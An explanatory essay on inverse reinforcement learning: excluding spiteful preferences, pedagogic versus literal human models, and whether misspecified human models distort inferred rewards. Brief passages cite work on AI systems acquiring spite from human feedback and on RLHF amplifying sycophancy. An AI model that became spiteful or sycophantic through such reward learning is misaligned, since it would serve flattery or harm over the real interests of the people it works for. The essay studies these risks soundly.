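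Replacing manifest preferences with true ones mostly corrects errors in the planner, but excluding malice changes the reward function itself. The observer makes that change because of a moral decision about which wants deserve help, not because of anything in the person's behaviour.

Russell's lecture slides take a similar view. Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, proposes to "zero out" what he calls negative-altruism preferences, and includes pride and envy along with sadism. Pride and envy may seem much milder, but they have the same form. Let w_N be Nora's own welfare and w_M be Marcus's. If she also cares, with weight p, about being ahead of him, her reward is

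w_N + p(w_N − w_M) = (1 + p)w_N − p·w_M.

The last term is the same as a sadist's. Suppose p is 0.5 and Nora can have 4 units of welfare while Marcus has none, or 5 while he has 4. The first option is worth 6 to her and the second 5.5, so she chooses the first. An assistant that deleted the last term would choose the second for her. Both neighbours would have more welfare, but Nora would be less satisfied.

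People buy many things partly to keep up with others, so deleting every term for that motive could greatly change what a machine does for them. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists the preferences of evil individuals and the wish to be ahead of others among the open research problems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also notes that supporters of the preference-based approach acknowledge antisocial preferences as a difficulty.

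One objection to excluding cruel wishes is that a pleasure is good for the person who has it, whatever its source. Law's *Evil Pleasure* tests this idea on two superheroes who cause the same suffering and achieve the same good results, but only one of them enjoys making criminals suffer. If the enjoyment adds to his well-being, a utilitarian has to say that the sadist's world is better, which Law finds counterintuitive. But the enjoyment makes nobody in that world worse off, so it is hard to say whom the exclusion protects. Geoffrey Scarre defended utilitarianism by arguing that cruel pleasures undermine the self-respect that happiness requires. *Scarre on Evil Pleasures* (2009) replies that they plausibly undermine that self-respect only in part.

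Another objection is that Harsanyi excludes too few preferences. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore concern for the welfare of others, whether kind or malicious, unless it affects the welfare of the person who feels it. If kind wishes counted, someone with many well-wishers would matter more than someone with none.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted that we can always isolate the part of a preference to be excluded. A prejudiced person's wish about where to live may be so mixed up with dislike of a minority that no purely personal wish is left to count. Separating motives is especially difficult for inverse reinforcement learning, because choices show at best the total reward of an outcome, not the motives behind it. If Nora votes against Marcus's plan to extend his house, she may be envious, or she may want to keep the light in her kitchen.

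Dworkin's objection seems the most serious for a machine, because the machine has to recognise a cruel wish before it can exclude it. If it assumed that everyone's aims were good, it would conclude that Nora wants the light, and would help her block the extension. The assumption would also be false of many people. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes research on people's willingness to give something up to make others worse off. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* discusses the danger that an AI system could acquire spite from human preferences, and suggests filtering out human feedback that might encourage it.

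### When the best lesson is not the best action

The second claim, that the person wants the observer to succeed, is central to *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the rules require neither, because a robot that knows more about the reward function can earn more reward for both of them.

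The game requires only that the robot works for the person, not that the person is good. A thief would gladly teach a robot that worked for him which jewels he likes. But if a robot worked for both Nora and Marcus, Nora might gain by exaggerating how much she minds the noise of building work.

Ordinary requests also depend on cooperation. In *Human Compatible*, a woman named Harriet stops at a desert petrol station and asks her robot for coffee. Asking would make little sense unless she thought there was coffee nearby at a reasonable price, so the robot can infer that she thinks there is. If the nearest coffee turns out to be two hundred miles away, the robot should tell her that instead of setting off.

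Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show that the best lesson can differ from the best action. A paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The robot starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and assumes that she makes whatever is worth most to her at that moment. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better.

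| She makes | Worth of her items | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Worth of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Without the robot, making two staples would be her best choice. But from that choice the robot could infer only that θ is below 0.5. The average of the values below 0.5 is 0.25, which greatly overstates her preference for staples. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 in reward now and gains 4.10 later.

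More generally, making one of each leads to a total value of 51 whatever θ is, making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ), and making two paperclips leads to 92θ. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. An observer who assumes she is ignoring the robot will therefore conclude that she values the two items equally, even though she made one of each to teach the robot.

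Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people guiding a robot around a grid, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot inferred the reward with the maximum-entropy method. It later lost less reward if the simulated person had chosen a route to teach it rather than only to collect reward. In the illustrated example, a person acting only for reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a teacher visited both good areas. Teaching worked best if the robot expected moderate noise in the person's choices, because perfect choices fit too many reward functions.

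### Which wrong guess about teaching costs more

These results raise the question of whether a robot should assume that people are teaching it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) measures how much a robot gains by correctly assuming this. In its simulated kitchen, a Boltzmann-rational person wants one of several dishes and can't or won't say which. In one case with two recipes, the robot thinks she wants salad, but she wants soup. She waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects her to teach infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup. A robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning fails to infer what she wants from the same actions.

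With four recipes and β = 5, the person and robot made the right dish 97 per cent of the time when the person taught and the robot expected teaching, compared with 46 per cent under standard inverse reinforcement learning, where the person acts without regard to what the robot will infer. At β = 1, where choices are much noisier, the rates were only 29 and 24 per cent. The simulated person taught exactly as the robot expected, so these figures show the benefit of a correct assumption.

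Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens if the assumption is wrong. They call a person *literal* if she simply pursues her reward and *pedagogic* if she tries to teach it. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is learning from.

In one example, a robot has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot raises the probability that the grass is forbidden to two-thirds, while a pedagogic robot becomes certain of it. If the person is literal and the grass is allowed, the pedagogic robot will wrongly become certain that it is forbidden half of the time.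 The opposite mismatch is less harmful, because a literal robot observing a pedagogic person reaches the right conclusion with too little confidence.

Milli and Dragan proved a general version. Write U(person, robot) for the pair's shared payoff. Then

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. Wrongly assuming a literal person is therefore never worse than wrongly assuming a pedagogic one, though the proof doesn't establish how large the difference is.

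They then tested both robots on routes that 60 people had taken through small grids in an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for their own points. Others knew that another person would learn from their route and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus.

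The pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching, as the proof predicts. More surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. This is partly because people vary. The pedagogic model better described only 70 per cent of those who were asked to teach, while the literal model better described 90 per cent of the others. In simulations, this variation lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points. That was too little to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

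A mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's routes much better than either alone, but the robot inferred their rewards no more accurately with it. Milli and Dragan proved that a model which predicts behaviour better can even make inference worse. Some actions reveal the person's goal under either model, so predicting how often those actions occur improves the prediction score but not the inference. A model that predicts them well can still be worse at interpreting ambiguous actions.

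Both studies used small artificial tasks in which people could communicate only through their actions. They give reason to be cautious about assuming that people teach as a model predicts, but they provide little evidence about machines that people can talk to.

### Whether human observers presume good intentions

People also have to infer each other's aims, and their judgements depend partly on what they think is good. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who approves a programme to make money, knowing it will also affect the environment and saying he does not care about that. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent of people said he did so intentionally, but only 23 per cent said the same when it helped. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, found the same asymmetry in 2018.

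The chairman says in both stories that he is indifferent, so an observer who believed him would infer the same reward function in both. Some asymmetry would be reasonable if he had said nothing, because accepting a harm is evidence that he gives the environment little weight, while accepting a benefit shows only that he isn't strongly against it.

So people do not presume good intentions behind every act, but they are more generous about what a person is like deep down. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe reported in 2014 that people see morally good changes in others as closer to the *true self*, the deepest and most essential part of a person. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of the 2014 studies with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed for better or worse, or in a neutral way such as switching from one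 type of computer to another. They then said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society or others, or from neither.

Participants attributed 68 per cent of good changes to the true self, compared with 54 per cent of bad changes and 37 per cent of neutral ones. The moral quality of the change explained about 20 per cent of the relevant variation in answers, compared with 39 per cent in the much smaller original study. The pattern did not hold for every story. When a boss changed, participants were more likely to attribute the bad change to the true self than the good one.

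The story about alcohol resembles that of the smoker who wants to quit. 65 per cent of participants attributed the change to the true self when someone stopped drinking, compared with 35 per cent when someone started. In inverse reinforcement learning terms, participants tended to put sobriety in the reward function and drinking outside it, and their only evidence was the change itself and their own view of which state was better.

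The effect is weaker for other questions. *Addiction, Identity, Morality* asked how much the identity of a man named Jim had changed when he became a good or a bad person. Participants saw slightly less change when he became good, but the direction of the change explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in their answers. If Jim approved of the change, its direction made no difference.

People also differ in which changes they consider good. Lee and Feldman asked participants to rate, on a nine-point scale, how much a change was due to the true self emerging. Liberals gave an average of 6.1 to liberal changes, such as coming to support environmental protection, and 4.9 to conservative changes, such as becoming religious. Conservatives gave 5.6 and 6.6, respectively. This effect was much larger than in the original study. If a machine used such judgements to learn which desires really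 belong to a person, its conclusions would depend on the politics of the people who made the judgements.

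## How much a wrong assumption distorts the inferred reward

No behavioural model describes people exactly, so observers always work with one that is partly wrong. How much this matters depends on whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Researchers have proved both alarming and reassuring results, which differ mainly in what they assume about the reward function.

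### Accurate predictions from the wrong values

In an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans described ways an observer can misjudge what someone wants. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, an observer whose model leaves out forgetting may conclude that they like resetting them. If a pilot hits back by reflex when attacked, software that labels the blow as an ordinary action will treat it as evidence of what the pilot values.

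Testing how well an explanation predicts behaviour would expose some of these mistakes, but not all. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. An observer who knows about the goal but makes a few small mistakes about how the plan works could be right less often. Researchers who judged the two explanations by accuracy would then choose the wrong one. The mistake would show only if a shortcut to the goal appeared and the person took it.

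Steinhardt and Evans point to a precedent in language modelling, where models that treated a sentence as a simple sequence predicted the next word better than models based on trees, even though linguists had good reason to think that sentences are built like trees. They also note that the available records often leave out the goal. An online service's records may show that a student reads course notes every night, but not that the student later passes an exam and gets an internship.

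In a simulation, a person has nine days to write a paper. Writing it subtracts 1 unit of reward, and finishing it adds an unknown reward minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. A perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or never. The simulated person waits until the last day, as people often do with things they care about.

One observer assumes that the person chooses optimally apart from an unknown amount of noise. After the person has put off writing a paper for six days, this observer is very confident that finishing it is worth less to the person than the effort. When the person finally writes it, the observer can explain the behavior only by assuming very noisy choices. The observer's estimate therefore returns to roughly where it started, and after nine days of evidence the observer has learned almost nothing about how much the person cares. A second observer,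 who also allows for hyperbolic discounting, never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately, including in many hypothetical situations. People who reject the theory do so because of what they know about addiction. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that predicting someone's actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning their values, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

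### What it means for a model to be robust

Skalse and Abate gave the problem a precise form in 2023. Let g be the person's real planner and f the behavioural model that the observer assumes. A person with reward function R* behaves according to the policy g(R*). An observer with unlimited data looks for a reward function R′ that would explain this policy if f were true, so that

f(R′) = g(R*).

The model is *misspecified* if f and g differ. It is *robust* to this misspecification if every R′ that solves the equation is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. The definition also requires that f would lead to a reward function equivalent to R* if it were correct, and that g never produces behaviour that f rules out.

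Skalse and Abate treat two reward functions as equivalent in a weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in a stronger sense if they also rank all the other policies in the same order. The stronger sense matters when a machine can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

Suppose Ana makes two unrelated choices each day. One is between two restaurants, and the better one is worth 0.2 more to her. The other is between a safe and a dangerous route home, and the safe one is worth 20 more. She takes the better option 95 per cent of the time, however much is at stake. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1 will infer a reward difference of ln 19 ≈ 2.94 for each choice.

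The inferred reward function has the right optimal policy, which is to choose the better restaurant and the safe route. But suppose a machine can arrange only one of the two for Ana. Under her true reward function, the safe route with the worse restaurant is 19.8 units better than the dangerous route with the better restaurant, but the inferred reward function gives them the same value. The Boltzmann model is therefore robust to Ana's way of choosing in the weaker sense but not in the stronger one.

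### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann model is robust in the weaker sense to anyone who takes every action at least some of the time and the best action most often. It is robust in the stronger sense only to a wrong value of β. This is reassuring for researchers who set β by hand, because a wrong value rescales the rewards without changing their order.

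The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification. An observer who assumes optimality infers a reward function under which the person's actions are the best ones. That reward function has the right optimal policies only if the person does choose optimally, in which case the model is correct.

The maximum-entropy model comes between the two. It tolerates a wrong value of α, the weight on randomness, in the stronger sense. But a Boltzmann-rational person can mislead an observer who uses it, and a maximum-entropy person can mislead an observer who uses the Boltzmann model. For example, the driver can go straight to B or turn towards a fork with two more roads. If the direct road is worth 0.3 more than each of the others and α = 1, a maximum-entropy driver still turns towards the fork on 60 per cent of trips, because this model assigns value to having two options. An observer who uses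 the Boltzmann model will wrongly conclude that the roads beyond the fork are better.

The Boltzmann model can account for people's mistakes only when those mistakes are less common than their best choices. It doesn't fit someone who wants to quit smoking but smokes on most days, because their most frequent action is the mistake.

All three models also fail to be robust, even in the weaker sense, if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or transition function. Skalse and Abate found the result for discounting surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. In 2023 they expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to a nearly correct reward function, but they left the question for later work.

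### Nearly correct discount factors and transition functions

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far apart two reward functions are with a distance called STARC. STARC removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as units and potential shaping, then compares the rest. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so one contains almost no information about the other. A small distance also guarantees low regret for a machine that maximises the inferred reward function instead of the real one.

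They proved that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. Ana's choice between the café and the noodle bar shows why. Her real discount factor is 0.90, and her rewards are −1 for the walk, 8 on average for trying the café and 6 for noodles, so the café is worth 0.2 more to her than the noodle bar. An observer who knows that β is 1 can infer this difference from how often she chooses each restaurant, but wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.91. Both reward functions in the table fit her behaviour perfectly under that assumption.

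| Inferred reward function | Café's lead with factor 0.91 | Café's lead with factor 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk −1, café 8, noodles 6.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Walk −92, café 108, noodles 6.08 | 0.20 | −0.88 |

Ana's behaviour gives the observer no evidence against the second reward function, in which she hates walking and adores the café. If a machine combined this function with her real discount factor, it would send her to the noodle bar. It would still choose the café if it kept using a discount factor of 0.91, and the error would stay hidden until something changed.

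Potential shaping turns the first row into the second. Its changes to the reward cancel exactly only under the assumed discount factor. Under any other factor, part of the change remains, and a larger potential can make that part arbitrarily large.

A similar argument applies to the transition function. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right can end on the square directly to the right or on either of the two diagonal squares on that side, each with probability 1/3. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes, another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, and both give the opposite rewards for moving left. Trying to move right earns an average of 1 under both, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a floor that isn't slippery, the agent never moves diagonally, so the first reward function favours moving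 right and the second favours moving left.

An error about even one transition rules out any guarantee better than 0.5. The result also applies to false beliefs about the world, such as Ben's belief that the café is always full.

Skalse and Abate also considered an observer whose predictions are close to the person's real choice probabilities, whatever the person's rewards. In any model where behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including both noisy models, such predictions don't guarantee an accurate reward function. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that Ana goes to the café 50.25 per cent of the time if she prefers it by 0.01 and 49.75 per cent of the time if she prefers noodles by 0.01, so a change of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference.

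Getting such a weak preference wrong would usually do little harm. But someone with a strong preference and a very low β would also choose almost at random, and getting that person's preference wrong could do serious harm.

These are worst-case results, and the examples behind them can be strange, since few observers would believe that Ana values the walk at −92. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions could remove some of these cases. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount factor doesn't change which policies are optimal. But the observer must then be sure that the person's real reward function satisfies the restriction.

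### When the observer knows how the person discounts

Because people seem to discount hyperbolically, an obvious remedy is to use a model that does the same. Skalse and Abate studied this in the paper that contains the gym example, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. They first had to decide what good planning means for someone whose preferences change over time, and defined three kinds of agent:

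- A *resolute* agent keeps to the plan it made at the start, so it joins the gym and exercises.
- A *naïve* agent makes a new plan at each step without expecting to change its mind, so it joins and then goes home.
- A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it won't exercise, so it never joins.

All three kinds of agent behave identically under exponential discounting, but under hyperbolic discounting an observer has to know which kind the person is as well as how steeply they discount.

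An observer who knows a person's biases and choice noise may still be unable to identify their reward function. Suppose the observer knows that the person is naïve, chooses with Boltzmann noise at β = 1, and discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. The two reward functions below predict the same choices. Under both, joining has a discounted value 1 higher than the alternative at home, and exercising has a discounted value 1 lower than the alternative at the gym. The person therefore joins 73 per cent of the time and, after joining, exercises 27 per cent of the time.

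| Reward function | Joining | Exercising | Benefit afterwards | Worth of exercising at the gym, discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 11 |
| Likes being a member | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A machine might try to help by choosing what the person would choose if they discounted exponentially and so never reversed their plans. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would encourage the person to exercise under the first reward function and to go home under the second, but it could not tell from the person's choices which reward function is right.

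Skalse and Abate proved that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment where the task ends after a limited number of steps. The exception is a machine whose discounting over the first step matches the person's, which here means a factor of 0.5. Their result assumes the observer's model is correct, and they left open what happens if the observer assumes the wrong discount curve.

### A limit on the error

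Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward function by one or more unknown numbers, θ, and assume that a single value of θ best fits the data under the person's real planner. The observer chooses the value that makes the data most probable under the assumed model.

They measure the model's error by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the real probability to the assumed one, averaged over the person's choices. If Ana goes to the café 80 per cent of the time and the model predicts 75 per cent, the divergence is 0.007. It is zero only if the probabilities match.

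Their first main result is negative and concerns people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of observed actions and any assumed model, the person's real planner could differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead the observer to a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the maximum. This holds even if every observed action is the one the person was most likely to take.

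Their example has actions between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low actions, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. Suppose a person with θ near 0 vastly overrates actions very close to 1. An observer who sees this person choose 1 will infer that θ is close to 1. The overrated region is so narrow that it barely changes the person's overall behaviour, so the divergence stays small.

Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice. The bias has to affect exactly the actions that the observer sees. The person would also almost never choose an action as close to 1 as the observed one, so a larger sample would consist mostly of other choices.

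Their other main result gives a guarantee. If π* is the person's real policy, π̃ the assumed one, θ* the true value and θ̃ the inferred one, then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π*, π̃)].

The left-hand side is the squared error in θ, averaged over the data sets the person might produce. The right-hand side is the divergence at the true θ, averaged over the situations the person encounters. If the divergence halves, so does the bound on the squared error.

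The guarantee requires both policies to be *strongly log-concave* in θ, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. The model's fit to the data therefore gets steadily worse as θ moves away from its best value. When the divergence is small, the true θ fits almost as well as the best one, so the two must be close.

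A smoker who prefers quitting by 1 unit illustrates the guarantee. Let θ be the preference for smoking, between −1 and 1, with a true value of −1. A craving makes the person act as if smoking were worth more than it is. The observer uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and doesn't know about the craving.

| Strength of craving | Days smoked | Inferred θ | Divergence | Limit on squared error | Actual squared error |
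|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31% | −0.8 | 0.004 | 0.047 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 73% | 1 | 0.46 | 20 | 4 |

The weak craving causes a small error, close to the limit. The strong craving reverses the inferred preference. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the large divergence raises the limit to 20, well above 4, the largest squared error possible here. The theorem guarantees a small error only when the observer's model is nearly right, and it doesn't show that the Boltzmann model is nearly right about addiction.

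### When the condition fails

In Hong and colleagues' informal version of the condition, an action that has become less attractive as θ rises can't become more attractive again as θ rises further. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better won't make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple exception to this natural-sounding condition, a grid of nine squares in which the best move from the centre is up if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

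The same thing can happen whenever one action serves two purposes. Suppose a street leads to both the cheapest restaurant and the best one, while a middling restaurant lies in the other direction. People who care little about food and people who care a lot will both take the street. An observer who sees someone take it can't tell which kind of person they are, and a small error in the observer's model could move the estimate from one extreme to the other.

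The guarantee also weakens when people choose very reliably, because their choices then give little information about how strong a preference is. In the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1, the curvature at a reward gap of 5 is 0.0066, so 2/c is about 300.

Hong and colleagues also derived limits for particular biases. If the person discounts by γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

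2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible size of a reward. The limit shrinks to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the real one, but it can be very loose. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it is 4.4. That is nearly ten times the divergence that was enough to reverse the smoker's preference. So this limit gives little assurance about a particular case, although the actual divergence may be far smaller.

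### Simulated and human players

Hong and colleagues tested this theoretical relationship in three small grid worlds. A simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Thirty per cent of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others gave too little weight to the future. The observer assumed the person was noisily optimal and tried to infer the value of the goal. The error in the inferred value grew with the biases, but small divergences from the observer's assumption led to small errors.

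They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown number was the pad's position. One group of simulated players misjudged how much the engines would accelerate the craft, and another had not finished learning the game.

The researchers then collected games from ten human players and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the centre. An observer who assumes good play would tend to think they were aiming for where they crashed.

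The researchers started with a near-optimal player as the observer's model and gradually mixed in the imitated human policy. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the model became more human, and small differences between the model and the human policy did not cause large errors.

This is encouraging evidence that ordinary human errors don't behave like the adversarial example. But the observer had only one number to infer and knew that everyone was trying to land. The researchers also improved the model by moving it directly towards the target policy. Scientists who try to improve a model of human behaviour don't know that policy in advance, and could correct one bias while missing another that had been cancelling it out. The imitated policy also stayed fixed, whereas real players get better with practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that several earlier attempts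 to allow for human error also assume a fixed policy.

### Why the conclusions differ

Ana's example can support either conclusion. The observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.91 had three unknown rewards and could fit her behaviour with a walk worth −92. If that observer already knows that the walk is worth −1 and noodles are worth 6, only the value of trying the café has to be inferred. The same wrong discount factor then gives 7.2/0.91 = 7.91, which is about 1 per cent below the true value of 8.

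Hong and colleagues' experiments resemble this second case. Their theorem also excludes the first, because it requires strong log-concavity, which is impossible if two different values of θ produce the same policy. Every action would have to be more likely at the midpoint between those values than at either value, but the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1. The condition therefore excludes the potential shaping that Skalse and Abate use in their proof about discounting. Hong and colleagues say they set ambiguity aside because they consider it a separate issue. Skalse and Abate reply that ambiguity is present in most real problems, and their proofs show that it is hard to separate from errors in the model, since a small error can turn harmless ambiguity into a serious mistake.

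The two groups also measure errors in the reward function differently. Hong and colleagues use squared distance, which treats R and 2R as different, although they lead to the same behaviour. It also treats a slight preference for the café as close to a slight preference for noodles, although these lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate criticise it for both reasons, and Hong and colleagues accept that better measures exist. Skalse and Abate use STARC, which avoids these problems but counts a reversed preference as a complete error even if the preference is slight.

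The remaining difference is that Skalse and Abate consider the worst case, so one bad reward function, however unlikely, is enough to show that a model isn't robust. Hong and colleagues instead average over the data that a person with a particular reward function would produce.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) suggests that both views matter. It studies robots that are wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet in dull wrapping. A robot that assumes she saw both packets concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

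Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of error that a robot can make about the options available to a person, with 24 trials of each. The median regret was zero for every kind, so the error usually didn't change what the robot did. But in one kind, the person and the robot each considered options that the other didn't, and only the robot considered the best option. A few of those trials had regret so high that they dominated the average. In the most extreme cases, the robot took the person's choice to be the best available when it was the worst, and learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

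Skalse and Abate's work therefore shows that an accurate behavioural model isn't enough to guarantee an accurate reward function. The observer also needs well-founded limits on what the person might want, or more varied evidence. Hong and colleagues' work shows that improving the model is worthwhile once such limits make the reward function unique and the log-concavity condition holds. Neither result establishes how large the error would be for a real person with many unknown values. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relied on their guarantee when its condition failed could get a catastrophically wrong answer without knowing it.

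### Newer examples of large errors

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a mistake that is more natural than the bizarre bias in Hong and colleagues' adversarial example but can be just as harmful. In its example, a person spends most of the time in a neutral state worth 0. Sometimes they get the chance to go through an unpleasant state worth −1 to reach a state worth M, after which they return to the neutral state. The person compares steps by where they lead, but the learner assumes the person is judging how good each step is in itself.

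Suppose that M is 10 and the chance of leaving the neutral state is 10 per cent at each step. The person averages 0.75 units of reward per step. The learner scores the unpleasant state 7.5 higher than the neutral one, because it leads to something good. A machine that maximises these scores stays in the unpleasant state forever and earns −1 at each step. The learner makes this mistake despite having unlimited data, and the result holds for any chance of leaving between 0 and 1 if M is large enough. This is one constructed environment, but it is easy to mistake people's means for ends, as with the 99 days of boring work.

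*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a counterexample with four answers, a, b, c and d, for the reward models used to train chatbots, which rely on the Boltzmann formula. People prefer b to d 98 per cent of the time, d to c 94 per cent of the time, and c to b 64 per cent of the time. Because these preferences form a circle, no set of scores can reproduce them. If we average the log-odds from comparing a and b with c and d, weighted by how often the chatbot gives each answer, people favour a and b. But the best-fitting scores are higher on average for c and d, so developers who looked only at those scores would get people's overall preference backwards.

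Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that observing someone in different enough environments can guarantee that the inferred reward function works in new ones, even if the observer never fully identifies the person's actual reward function. But observing more environments doesn't correct a wrong model of the person, and a bias that the person has in every environment will distort all the evidence.

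*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups' work as evidence that reward inference can be very brittle, although Hong and colleagues were more optimistic about their own results. It proposes collecting behaviour from tasks where the reward is known and learning from these examples how behaviour relates to reward.

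## Whether people depart from rationality systematically

An observer who treats a strong craving as noise will conclude that a reluctant smoker likes to smoke. How often observers make this kind of mistake depends on how people choose, which psychologists and economists have been testing for more than half a century.

A systematic error recurs in the same direction, in many people and in more than one setting, and random error alone can't produce it. A single choice can't show that an error is systematic, because the Boltzmann model gives every choice some probability. Researchers therefore look at pairs of choices.

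Suppose two questions offer a person the same outcomes in different words. In the Boltzmann model, the choice probabilities depend only on βΔ, and rewording doesn't change the gap Δ. If the person's chance of taking an option falls from 70 to 60 per cent, the new wording might only have made them more careless, because a lower β moves every probability towards 50 per cent. If it falls to 40 per cent, carelessness can't explain the drop, because β never changes which option the person takes more often.

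Switches between choices can also help distinguish noise from systematic departures from rationality. Someone who takes an option with probability p each time will take it and then reject it with probability p(1 − p), and will reject it and then take it with the same probability. Noise therefore makes the two kinds of switch equally common, and neither can happen more than 25 per cent of the time.

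### Choices between gambles

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that people choosing between gambles depart systematically from expected utility theory, which holds that people maximise the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the outcomes. For example, people overvalue certainty, as in the Allais paradox, and give small probabilities too much weight. Kahneman and Tversky put each question to between 64 and 141 people. They called their own account of these choices *prospect theory*.

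A team led by Kai Ruggeri repeated 17 of the 20 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. According to *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), the results matched the originals for 94 per cent of the questions and for 12 of 13 comparisons between questions. Most of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest was the tendency to avoid risk with gains but seek it with losses, which appeared in 73 per cent of the tests across countries.

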